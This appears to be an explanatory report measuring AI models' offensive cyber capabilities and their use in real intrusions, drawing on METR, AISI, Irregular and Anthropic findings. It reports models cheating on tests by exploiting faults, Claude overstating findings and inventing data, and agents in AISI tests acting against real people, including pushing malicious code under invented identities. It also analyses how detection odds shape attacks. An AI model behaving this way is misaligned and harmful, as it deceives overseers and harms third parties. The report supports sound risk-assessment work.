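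In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, when reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, first appeared. Leaving out any single model puts the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so it doesn't depend heavily on any one model.

AISI then tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and both performed well above the trend line for either doubling time. AISI couldn't tell whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

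The table converts these doubling times into growth per year.

| Source | Kind of task | Models released | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Software | Since 2019 | 50% | 6.5 months | 3.6 times |
| METR | Software | Since 2023 | 50% | 4.3 months | 6.9 times |
| Peters | Security | 2019 to mid-2025 | 50% | 5 months | 5.3 times |
| Lyptus, quoted by Clark | Security | Since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
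| Lyptus, quoted by Clark | Security | Since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| AISI, November 2025 estimate | Security | Up to late 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 estimate | Security | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |

For recent models, three groups using different tasks and success rates all find that the horizon doubles roughly every four to six months. The share of tasks that models complete, which doesn't depend on estimates of human time, has also risen fast. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) compares OpenAI's August 2025 results for GPT-5 with those for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released that November. The success rate rose from 40% to 80% on CVE-Bench, a test built from real flaws in web applications, and from 27% to 76% on OpenAI's own capture-the-flag problems.

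### Why the pace is more certain than the level

Most of the difference between the best models' six-minute horizon on security tasks in June 2025 and their three-hour horizon in February 2026 must come from how the two studies measured the horizon. Growth from six minutes to three hours in eight months would mean about five doublings, or one every seven weeks, which is far faster than either Peters or Lyptus found within their own data. Projecting back from Lyptus's three hours at the recent pace it found gives the best models of mid-2025 a horizon of a little over an hour.

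The human times are one likely cause. Peters had already suggested that they could account for a large part of the gap between his six minutes and METR's result for software. For the hardest problems, he used the time the first team took to solve them in a competition. These teams were among the best in the world and sometimes had several members working in parallel, whereas METR timed hired professionals. Peters also used the competition times as reference points when estimating how long other problems take. If a problem takes an ordinary professional five hours and a champion team one hour, a model that solves it gets credit for only a one-hour task.

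Dividing every human time by five would also divide every model's horizon by five. On a logarithmic chart, the line would move down but keep the same slope, so the doubling time would not change. A study can therefore be badly wrong about how long the horizons are and still measure fairly well how fast they are growing.

Peters suggests other reasons for the low figure. One wrong step often makes an attack fail completely, with little sign of what went wrong, while a programmer can usually test and correct code. His test conditions may also have lowered the figure, since each model had one attempt at each task and, on the competition problems, could use its tools at most 15 or 25 times.

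However, the two studies agree less closely on pace than their similar figures suggest. Peters's five-month doubling time covers models since 2019, and Lyptus's figure for that period is 9.8 months. A line that reaches six minutes in mid-2025 and doubles every five months starts at a small fraction of a second in late 2019. Lyptus put GPT-2, the best model of that time, at about 30 seconds. The studies disagree even more about early models than about recent ones, so their similar growth rates are partly a coincidence.

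METR's software data provide a better test of the argument about levels. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis while treating the human task times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed much more. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would make them too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

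ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one bias that might make the measured pace slower than the true pace. If METR gave its harder tasks to its better professionals, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the times for easy ones, and the measurements would understate the length of the tasks that newer models can solve.

Another bias works in the opposite direction. Peters thinks it nearly certain that many of his public problems were in the models' training data, where a model could have learned the answers. Newer models are more likely to have been trained on these problems, which would make progress look faster than it was.

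### How much the token budget matters

A model's measured time horizon depends heavily on its token budget. When Lyptus raised GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from two million tokens to ten million, the model's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. At the recent rate of improvement Lyptus measured, developers would need about ten months to make models that much better. An attacker can get the same improvement immediately by paying for more tokens, which were cheap even in AISI's tests with a budget of 50 million.

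This result is for one model, and 10.5 hours is longer than nearly all the tasks in the study, so the exact multiple is uncertain. But AISI also reports that it deliberately holds models back in its own tests, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and a simple scaffold, because without the cap they succeed so often that it can't calculate a horizon. On its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing longer attacks, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and finds that performance would probably keep improving with more.

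A fixed cap on the budget can also hide part of the growth. AISI finds that a larger budget helps recent models more than older ones, so a doubling time measured under a tight cap is probably too long. If a larger budget multiplied every model's horizon by the same amount, the doubling time wouldn't change. Lyptus's researchers also think they are underestimating the rate of progress.

### When the tests become too easy

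To find a model's 50% horizon, testers need tasks that it fails about half the time. If the model succeeds at nearly every task in a suite, the suite is saturated, and testers have to guess how far beyond the longest task its success rate would fall to 50%. A few lucky or unlucky attempts can change that guess enormously.

AISI's suite had only six tasks that take people eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five every time within the token cap, and the sixth every time without the cap. Six tasks are a very small sample. A model that could solve only 61% of such tasks would still have about a 5% chance of solving six picked at random.

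METR had more long tasks, but by early 2026 it was also running short of tasks hard enough to test the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

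METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more when it revised its task suite in January 2026. It warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable when it added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026.

Cheating made the measurements less reliable. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and caught it cheating, by exploiting faults in the tests or using forbidden methods, more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. Counting cheating as failure, as METR normally does, gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement.

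Peters had the same trouble on a smaller scale in 2025, when he caught models searching the web for published solutions to the competition problems. Finding an existing answer is useful in a real intrusion, but it doesn't show that the model could have solved the problem itself.

Longer and harder tests can restore the measurement for a while, as METR's new tasks did in November 2026. AISI has also made harder tests, but models are catching up quickly. By December, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest cyber range AISI had built (Kovacs, 2026, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*). AISI's comparison of models on 70 narrow tasks from July 2026 gives success rates instead of horizons. Such results confirm that newer models are better at security tasks, but they can't be converted directly into a doubling time.

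The newest models succeed at so many of the test tasks that testers can no longer measure their ability. This saturation limits what anyone can conclude about these models, but it is poor evidence that progress has slowed.

### Tidy tasks and untidy work

A more serious objection is that test tasks are much tidier than real work. METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and a program can check the answers. Most jobs involve other people, and success is harder to define. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

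*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performed at real work inside the companies. The extrapolated horizons at 80% success were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. That work was mostly AI research, so the same ratios may not apply to hacking, but they are a strong reason not to read a one-week horizon as the ability to replace an employee for a week.

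Intrusions resemble the tests in some ways and ordinary jobs in others. METR likens its human times to those of a new employee or a freelancer who doesn't know the project, and an intruder doesn't know the victim's network either. Parts of an attack are also easy to check, since an exploit either gives access to a machine or doesn't. Agents can see whether an attempt worked and try again, much as they do in METR's tasks.

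Other parts depend on judgement. An attacker can't run a program to find out immediately whether a stolen file was worth the risk, or whether a victim will pay. METR's November 2026 update found models weakest at judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

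Newsroom America gives a likely reason for the gap. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the solution, but it is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm. METR's two judgement tasks have little to do with crime, and models could quickly get better at this kind of work if developers find better ways to train them. For now, the fast doubling times apply mainly to the technical work of an attack. They are much weaker evidence about choosing targets and weighing risks, the decisions that people would keep under the leverage view.

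## Whether test results carry over to real networks

Time horizons mostly come from tests in which an agent solves one self-contained problem at a time. An intruder has to solve dozens in a row on an unfamiliar network, possibly while defenders try to force them out. Since 2025, researchers have brought their tests closer to those conditions, and the best agents can now take over a well-secured simulated network without help. Much less is known about how agents would perform against alert human defenders.

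### How errors compound over a long attack

Suppose an attack has 32 steps, the agent gets one try at each, and a single failure ends the attack. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the whole attack succeeds with probability p³². That is about 72% if each step is 99% reliable and about 19% if each is 95% reliable. An agent needs 97.9% reliability at every step for an even chance of finishing, and 99.7% for a 90% chance.

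Agents usually get more than one try at a step, though. If an agent notices that a step has failed and makes a second, independent attempt, its success rate per step rises from 95% to 99.75%, because the step now fails only if both attempts do. Over 32 steps, that raises the chance of finishing from 19% to 92%. An agent that recovers from its mistakes can therefore finish more often than one that makes fewer mistakes but can't recover.

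Retrying helps less when the attempts fail for the same reason. An agent that doesn't know how to do a step will fail it every time, just as GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of METR's tasks near its time horizon.

Retrying also gives defenders more chances to notice. Let d be the chance that a failed attempt gets the agent caught and removed, and suppose the agent can otherwise retry for as long as it likes. Its chance of eventually completing a step, q, is the chance of succeeding at once plus the chance of failing unnoticed and starting again:

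q = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)q, which gives q = p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d))

With p at 95%, an agent that is never caught always finishes eventually. If a fifth of its failures get it caught, it finishes all 32 steps 72% of the time. If half do, it finishes 44% of the time, and if all do, the figure is back to 19%. The agent is equally skilled in each case, so a test on a network without defenders can make it look far more dependable than it would be on a network with them.

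### AISI's simulated networks

AISI built a cyber range, The Last Ones, that simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Agents could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

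In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attack on The Last Ones. Mythos Preview finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. It got stuck among the ordinary computers in Cooling Tower and couldn't finish, so that result is weak evidence of how well it would attack industrial equipment.

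By May, AISI had tested a newer version of the same model, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, finishing three times in ten would take about 96.3% reliability per step, and finishing six times in ten about 98.4%. A gain of about two percentage points per step would therefore double the number of complete attacks. With only ten attempts, however, six successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

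The networks in these two ranges were small and undefended, and the agents started with access to them. There was no security team, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alerts, so d was zero. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself once given access, but it couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI then built a series of harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes the hardest, a simulated company with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way to take it over. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months working on the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the NCSC reviewed the design. Both Astra models solved the range every time.

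| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, May version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, April version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, May version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs |
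| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Constantin also reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its ranges. Agents that work this way can recover from failed steps. Months earlier, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had listed failure to recover from simple errors as one reason agents still needed people.

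A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed twelve times in a row about 5% of the time, so twelve straight successes don't prove near-perfect reliability. A set-up error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which makes the results a weaker guide to who could repeat them with the public versions than to what the models can do.

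The most important difference between Zero Energy and a real company is that Zero Energy had no security team watching the network and responding. Such a team raises d, whereas strong security controls lower p by making each step harder.

Not every strong model can do what the Astra models did. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares an open-weight model with a commercial one from June 2026 on three new ranges with stronger security measures. The two performed about equally well, and neither completed AISI's hardest range.

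### Larger networks and missing information

Real networks also contain many machines that have nothing to do with the attack. *RangeFactory* (2026) measured how this clutter affects AI agents by placing each of 287 attack chains in four versions of a network, for a total of 1,148 test networks. Each model's success rate was about ten percentage points lower in the most cluttered version than in the least cluttered. The median number of tool calls was 51% to 74% higher, and the time taken was 71% to 84% longer.

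If an agent needs 50% more actions, a large budget can make up for most of the difference on an unmonitored network, but on a monitored one the extra actions give someone more chances to notice.

How much an agent was told about its task also had a large effect on its success. *RangeFactory* tested four models at three levels of information, none of which included instructions for the exploits. Success rates were similar at the first two levels, but every model did much better at the third. Even then, the best model failed on nearly half the ranges. These tests predate GPT-6 Astra, so the failure rate is probably out of date, but the benefit of information supports the leverage view. An operator who knows the target may be able to supply facts that the agent would otherwise spend hours looking for, or never find.

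### AI agents beside professional testers

A simulated network contains only what its designers thought to include. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on a real one, the computer science networks of a large research university, with about 8,000 machines in use. The researchers paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to look for weaknesses for at least ten hours. They gave the same task to several AI agents, including two versions of their own scaffold, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns work to other models and another component checks the findings.

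Each participant started with the access of an ordinary student account. Participants earned points for each weakness based on its severity and the technical skill needed to find and exploit it. They earned fewer points if they confirmed that a weakness existed but didn't exploit it.

| Rank of 15 | Participant | Valid findings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Professional | 13 of 13 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 9 of 11 | 95.2 |
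| 3 | Professional | 8 of 8 | 90.0 |
| 4 | Professional | 13 of 13 | 85.8 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 38.6 |
| 14 | CyAgent, an earlier security agent, with Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 of 7 | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent with GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS outscored nine of the ten professionals. The researchers devised both the scoring and the agent, but the result doesn't depend much on how they combined the points. That version ranks second on severity alone, and third on either technical complexity or the number of valid findings. Three other agents found nothing, because two refused the task and one stalled early.

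The study also shows that scores on a narrow test can badly understate how well an AI system performs on a real network. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag problems, GPT-5 solved 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a difference that Lin and colleagues put down to chance. On the university network, the same model scored 53.2 with ARTEMIS and 19.4 with CyAgent. ARTEMIS added little to the model's knowledge of security, but it kept the work organised over many hours, and the Cybench problems were too short for that to help.

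False alarms were the agents' most obvious weakness. Seven of the 22 findings (32%) that ARTEMIS submitted across its two versions were invalid, compared with two of the 71 (3%) that the ten professionals submitted. In one case, ARTEMIS reported a successful login when the site had only sent it back to the login page. Such a mistake wastes a few minutes of the client's time in a test, but an agent carrying out an unsupervised attack might base its next steps on it.

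People also did better when the work required a graphical interface. Eight of the ten professionals found a critical weakness in a remote-control device that they operated through a web page. ARTEMIS struggled with the page, reported some minor faults in the same device and moved on. The best professionals were more likely to use one weakness to get further into the network, while ARTEMIS tended to report each weakness straight away. That would be a serious handicap in a real intrusion, where the first weakness is rarely much use by itself.

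The agents also had some advantages over the professionals. ARTEMIS pursued as many as eight leads at once, whereas one professional noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it. Both versions of ARTEMIS also broke into an old server that the professionals gave up on because their browsers couldn't load its page.

Lin and colleagues compare ARTEMIS at $18 an hour with a professional at $60 an hour, but the $18 version finished seventh. The version that finished second cost $59 an hour. In 2025, then, strong work from ARTEMIS cost roughly as much as a professional's, and the cheaper version's work was middling. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168 over 15.4 hours, or about $11 an hour.

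This study tested GPT-5 and other models from 2025 or earlier. Agents have since become much more capable, so the study's ranking is a low estimate of what they can do now. However, the test was easier than a real intrusion in some ways. The agents worked on a real network with real security controls, but the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. A researcher also watched each agent throughout, ready to stop it, though nobody had to.

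### Real products, from easy to elite

Irregular studies the same question using real products. In December 2025, its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reported that models' success rate on its hard problems rose from near zero in mid-2025 to about 60% by late autumn. The company still thought fully autonomous intrusions were out of reach. Models were good at choosing the next command but poor at sticking to a plan over thousands of actions, remembering what they had learned about the network, and changing course when a route was blocked.

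Less than a year later, Irregular worked with OpenAI to compare GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. In the main test, FrontierCyber, a model must achieve a security objective against current, off-the-shelf software or hardware that has no planted flaw. The other two tests are a set of multi-stage attack scenarios and a set of narrower exercises in particular skills.

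| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| Multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Network attack exercises | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws, exercises | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion exercises | 51% | 52% |

The multi-stage scenarios test planning, adaptation and recovery from failure, which Irregular had found lacking. GPT-6 Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, so these weaknesses are clearly shrinking. But its 59% average is still well below what an operator would want before letting an agent attack a valuable target unsupervised.

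The difficulty tiers are rough. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains that the company estimates each challenge's difficulty before a model attempts it, and both models then did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Evidently some challenges that look difficult to the company are fairly easy for a model. Errors in these estimates are less likely to explain the complete failure on Elite challenges.

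Success in this test also doesn't always mean an attack would work on an ordinary user's machine. GPT-6 Astra found a previously unknown flaw in part of a common browser and ran its own code there, but Irregular had disabled the layer of protection that normally contains such an attack. A real attacker would have needed another flaw to get past that layer.

The evasion score hardly changed while almost everything else improved. If agents get better at each step but no better at avoiding detection, they will still get through monitored networks more often, because they will make fewer failed attempts that could be noticed. If half of all failed attempts get the agent caught, raising p, the success rate per attempt, from 95% to 99% raises its chance of completing 32 steps from 44% to 85%.

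That calculation assumes that only failed steps alert defenders. Successful steps can too, such as when an administrator's account suddenly copies thousands of files. If each of the 32 successful steps carries even a 2% risk of getting the agent caught, its chance of finishing is at most about 52%, no matter how skilled it is at everything else. Beyond a certain level of skill, then, whether an agent can work on a defended network depends mostly on whether it can avoid detection.

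Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". This seems to conflict with OpenAI's rating of the model's cyber capability as "Critical". One way for a model to meet that threshold is to be able to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. According to Constantin, AISI said that its Zero Energy results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the threshold.

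Both findings can be right, because "hardened" covers a wide range of protection levels. Zero Energy follows many of the recommended defensive practices, and most real companies probably fall short of its standard. Some targets, such as the products in the Elite tier, are even better protected.

### Networks with someone defending them

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested the same attacking agent on the same simulated networks with and without an AI defender. The defender could strengthen the machines, watch for intruders and respond during the attack. Depending on the network, the attacker achieved 41% to 100% of its objectives without the defender and 0% to 55% with it.

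On two networks, one with six machines and one with 30, the most effective defence cut the attacker's success from complete to none. In a military scenario, the attacker went from capturing all 16 machines to capturing none. In a corporate scenario, the defender slowed the attacker to a third of its former speed and cut the number of machines it captured by 45%.

In the corporate scenario, a smaller defending model detected the attacker ten times faster than the larger one did, but then locked itself out and failed to change the network's credentials. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender. Because detection alone didn't stop the attacker, d has to mean the chance of being both detected and removed.

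These results probably overstate how well the defence would do on real networks. In one of the set-ups, the defending agent had full control of every machine and could change settings across the whole network within minutes, which many companies would hesitate to let an AI system do. On some of the networks, each session lasted only an hour, so the defender only had to delay the attacker. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues mostly work for Alias Robotics, which makes the smaller defending model, and some work for the company that supplied the military and corporate scenarios. The attacking agent was also weaker than the Astra models, although a defender could use a stronger model too.

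Ordinary monitoring may do much less. AISI set agents to find weaknesses in a copy of its own systems with exactly the same defences as the original. One basic commercial alerting system didn't flag any of the agents' activity as a security event. This was a single product on a single network, but many companies rely on something similar, and for them d may be close to zero.

Tests have also accidentally brought agents into contact with real people. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs on two cyber ranges in July 2026, in which AISI gave agents internet access. In ten of the runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press for its acceptance. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI's security team then noticed unusual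 traffic and shut the tests down.

The most serious attempts failed because people were paying attention, although AISI warns that several nearly succeeded. A few accidents under deliberately permissive conditions can't show how often such attempts would succeed. OpenAI's models did get into Hugging Face that summer, also during a security test, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026).

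The tests now support the delegation view for networks that nobody watches. An operator who had access to such a network and a model as good as GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards disabled would gain little by approving each step, because the agent would probably finish anyway. The tests do not similarly support leaving an agent alone on a network where people respond to alerts. AISI said in May 2026 that it was working on ranges with active defences, but its published results so far come from networks where nobody responded to the attacks.

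None of these studies compared an agent working alone with the same agent under an experienced operator. The closest is a small experiment by Lin and colleagues, who gave ARTEMIS hints of varying detail about four weaknesses that it had missed and professionals had found. With hints, the agent found each weakness at least once. The researchers concluded that it had more trouble recognising promising weaknesses than exploiting them.

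If that is still true of newer models, an operator could help the agent a lot with very little work, just by pointing it at the right machine. But the researchers already knew where the weaknesses were. An operator facing an unfamiliar network would have to guess, and wrong guesses would waste the agent's time and give defenders more activity to notice.

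## How much of real attacks AI has carried out

In several real attacks since 2025, AI has done most of the hands-on work. In a few of those, it ran for hours or days with little supervision. People still chose most of the targets and handled the money.

Nearly all the evidence comes from AI developers, security companies and government agencies, and each sees only part of an operation. An AI developer can read the instructions an operator gave its model, so its logs are the best available guide to who made which decisions, but they leave out whatever the operator did by hand or with another company's model. Investigators working for a victim can establish what an intruder took and how quickly, but they can't easily tell whether a person approved a command, because it looks much the same on the victim's network either way.

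Researchers sometimes find an attacker's server unprotected. They can then examine the software on it to see how its builder meant an attack to run, but often can't tell how many attacks succeeded. In other cases, investigators have only a piece of code and must judge from its style whether an AI model wrote it.

### An espionage campaign with human approvals

Anthropic's report on the 2025 espionage campaign is still the most detailed account of a single operation. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. If a handful means five, the group got into about one target in six.

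The operators entered a target. Claude, Anthropic's model, then surveyed the target's systems without guidance, often while working on several other victims. After that it worked by itself except at three points where it needed a person's approval: before breaking in, before using stolen passwords to go further into a network, and before taking the data.

Anthropic gives typical times for two parts of an intrusion. Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and getting in, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Claude then spent two to six hours going through a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes deciding what to take. If the operator's shorter times went with Claude's shorter times, and the longer with the longer, the operator supplied 3% to 5% of the working time.

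That is well below Anthropic's estimate that people supplied 10% to 20% of the effort across the whole campaign, while AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The operators may have spent the rest of their time starting new attacks or maintaining their software. Anthropic based its estimate on the pace, number and pattern of requests, but it doesn't explain how it converted these into a percentage, so AI's share is best read as "most of the work".

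At its busiest, the system made several requests per second, too fast for a person to have typed each command. That rate doesn't show how carefully the operators considered their few decisions.

Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally invented data. Some of the passwords it reported didn't work, and some discoveries it presented as important were public information. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

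Ten minutes is not long to check four hours of such work. The operators may have checked more at other times, or they may have approved some steps largely on trust and so supervised the campaign less closely than the three approval points imply. The obstacle has probably shrunk since then. GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's Zero Energy range in all twelve attempts, which it could hardly have done if it often misled itself in this way.

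When the report came out, some security researchers complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses or file signatures that help other organisations look for the same intruder. The complaint is fair, because without such traces outsiders have to take Anthropic's word that the intrusions happened and that a Chinese group was responsible.

However, indicators would not have settled how much the AI did, because they can help confirm that an intruder was on a network but not who approved each step. The evidence for that is in Anthropic's logs, and the report contains only the company's summary of them. Anthropic also had mixed motives. The report was embarrassing because the company's own product had done the hacking, but it also advertised the product's abilities and urged companies to use AI for defence.

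Anthropic also found signs that the group passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying. The 80% to 90% figure may not cover those teams' work.

### What 832 banned accounts show

A single campaign can't show what attackers usually do. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched 13,873 actions by these accounts to MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques.

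Most of the attackers used AI to prepare for attacks. About 69% used it to develop tools, nearly always malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, so GTG-1002 was far from typical by this measure.

The 6.5% is the share of accounts that used Claude for lateral movement, so it doesn't show how many attackers reached that stage. An attacker who had Claude write the malware and then moved through the network by hand, or with another company's model, would count as not using AI for lateral movement.

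The study also found that 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An operator can have a coding agent write one program and do everything else personally, so this figure doesn't measure how many attacks were autonomous. Accounts that used Claude Code were also no riskier, on average, than those that used only the ordinary chat window.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The score adds up how threatening the attacker is, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. It doesn't measure supervision, so an operator who approved every step of a serious break-in could score higher than one who left an agent alone with a minor task. Scores could also rise because the models had improved, even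 if attackers supervised them as closely as before.

The study's selection of accounts matters as much as its scoring. It included an account only if the attacker used Claude, Anthropic noticed, and its staff knew enough about the activity to match it to MITRE's techniques. It therefore misses people who used other models or hid their purpose well. It also misses banned accounts that left few details, and those accounts may well have been the less serious ones.

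Such selection wouldn't by itself create a rise over time, but a change in selection could. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. For it to explain all of the increase, with the true mix of attackers unchanged, Anthropic's chance of catching and documenting a riskier account, relative to a low-risk one, would have had to rise to about two and a half times its earlier level.

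There are also signs of a real change in what attackers asked for. In the second half of the year, Guru and colleagues recorded 8.9% more cases of attackers using Claude to look for accounts on a victim's systems and 6.2% more of automated data theft, while tool development fell by 12%. Attackers who ask for help with the first two have usually broken into a network already. These modest shifts suggest that attackers were using AI in more of each operation. The study has no figures on whether they were also checking the AI's work less.

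### Agents that ran for hours or days

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) comes closer to answering that. It describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, with more detail about what people did in each. The table covers five of the groups.

| Group | Operators | What agents did with little or no supervision | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
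| GTG-20006 | Russian spies | Renewed stolen access and copied files from victims' cloud storage on a schedule | Made each targeting decision and refined the agents' instructions |
| GTG-50014 | Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion group | Did nearly all the work in a theft of login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours | Set general goals and demanded ransoms |
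| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking spies, including two undergraduates | Searched for software flaws and collected public documents around the clock | Built the system and took part in some intrusions |
| GTG-50020 | A Russian-speaking criminal | Tried to break into the web applications of live targets | Set the limits for each target and tried to profit from stolen data |
| GTG-50029 | A lone French-speaking activist | Surveyed, attacked and stole from several victims at once | Pursued political targets and published stolen data |

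Anthropic puts GTG-50014, GTG-50020 and GTG-50029 at the autonomous end of its range. Their agents worked on several victims in parallel for hours or days with minimal human input or supervision. They were clearly more autonomous than GTG-1002's agents, which waited for approval at each critical point. The activist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. GTG-50020 attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days but failed in its main aim of getting access to an unreleased Claude model.

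The ShinyHunters affiliates often gave an agent a stolen password and a general goal, then left it to explore the victim's systems, write its own programs and work until it finished. According to Anthropic, the operators often didn't understand the systems they were stealing from. Having such an operator approve each step would have added little, because they couldn't have recognised a mistake.

GTG-20006 shows that spies can keep control of the important choices while delegating repetitive work completely. Its operators made each targeting decision themselves, while scheduled jobs maintained the stolen access without human involvement. When security products detected the group's malware, AI agents rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it.

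Some of the unattended work posed little risk to the attackers. GTG-10007 had 13 agents collecting publicly available material on a schedule with no human in the loop, and downloading a public document carries little risk of losing access to a victim. The group's operators did more of the work themselves during intrusions.

Anthropic concludes that attackers were still heavily involved in choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from them, and that several of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a person directed every step. Both conclusions fit the leverage view. AI made attacks cheaper and faster, but not necessarily more serious.

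This report is the strongest public evidence on supervision, because Anthropic could see what many of the operators asked its models to do. Unlike the 2025 report, it includes indicators of compromise for several groups, so other organisations can check some of its claims. But Anthropic chose the cases because they were the most notable and novel it had found, and warns that they aren't typical. They therefore can't be used to estimate how many attackers have gone as far as these did.

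### Google's reports from February to November 2026

Google sees different parts of an attack because it monitors the use of its own models and its subsidiary Mandiant investigates break-ins for the victims. During 2026, Google's threat analysts described attackers handing more and more of the work to AI.

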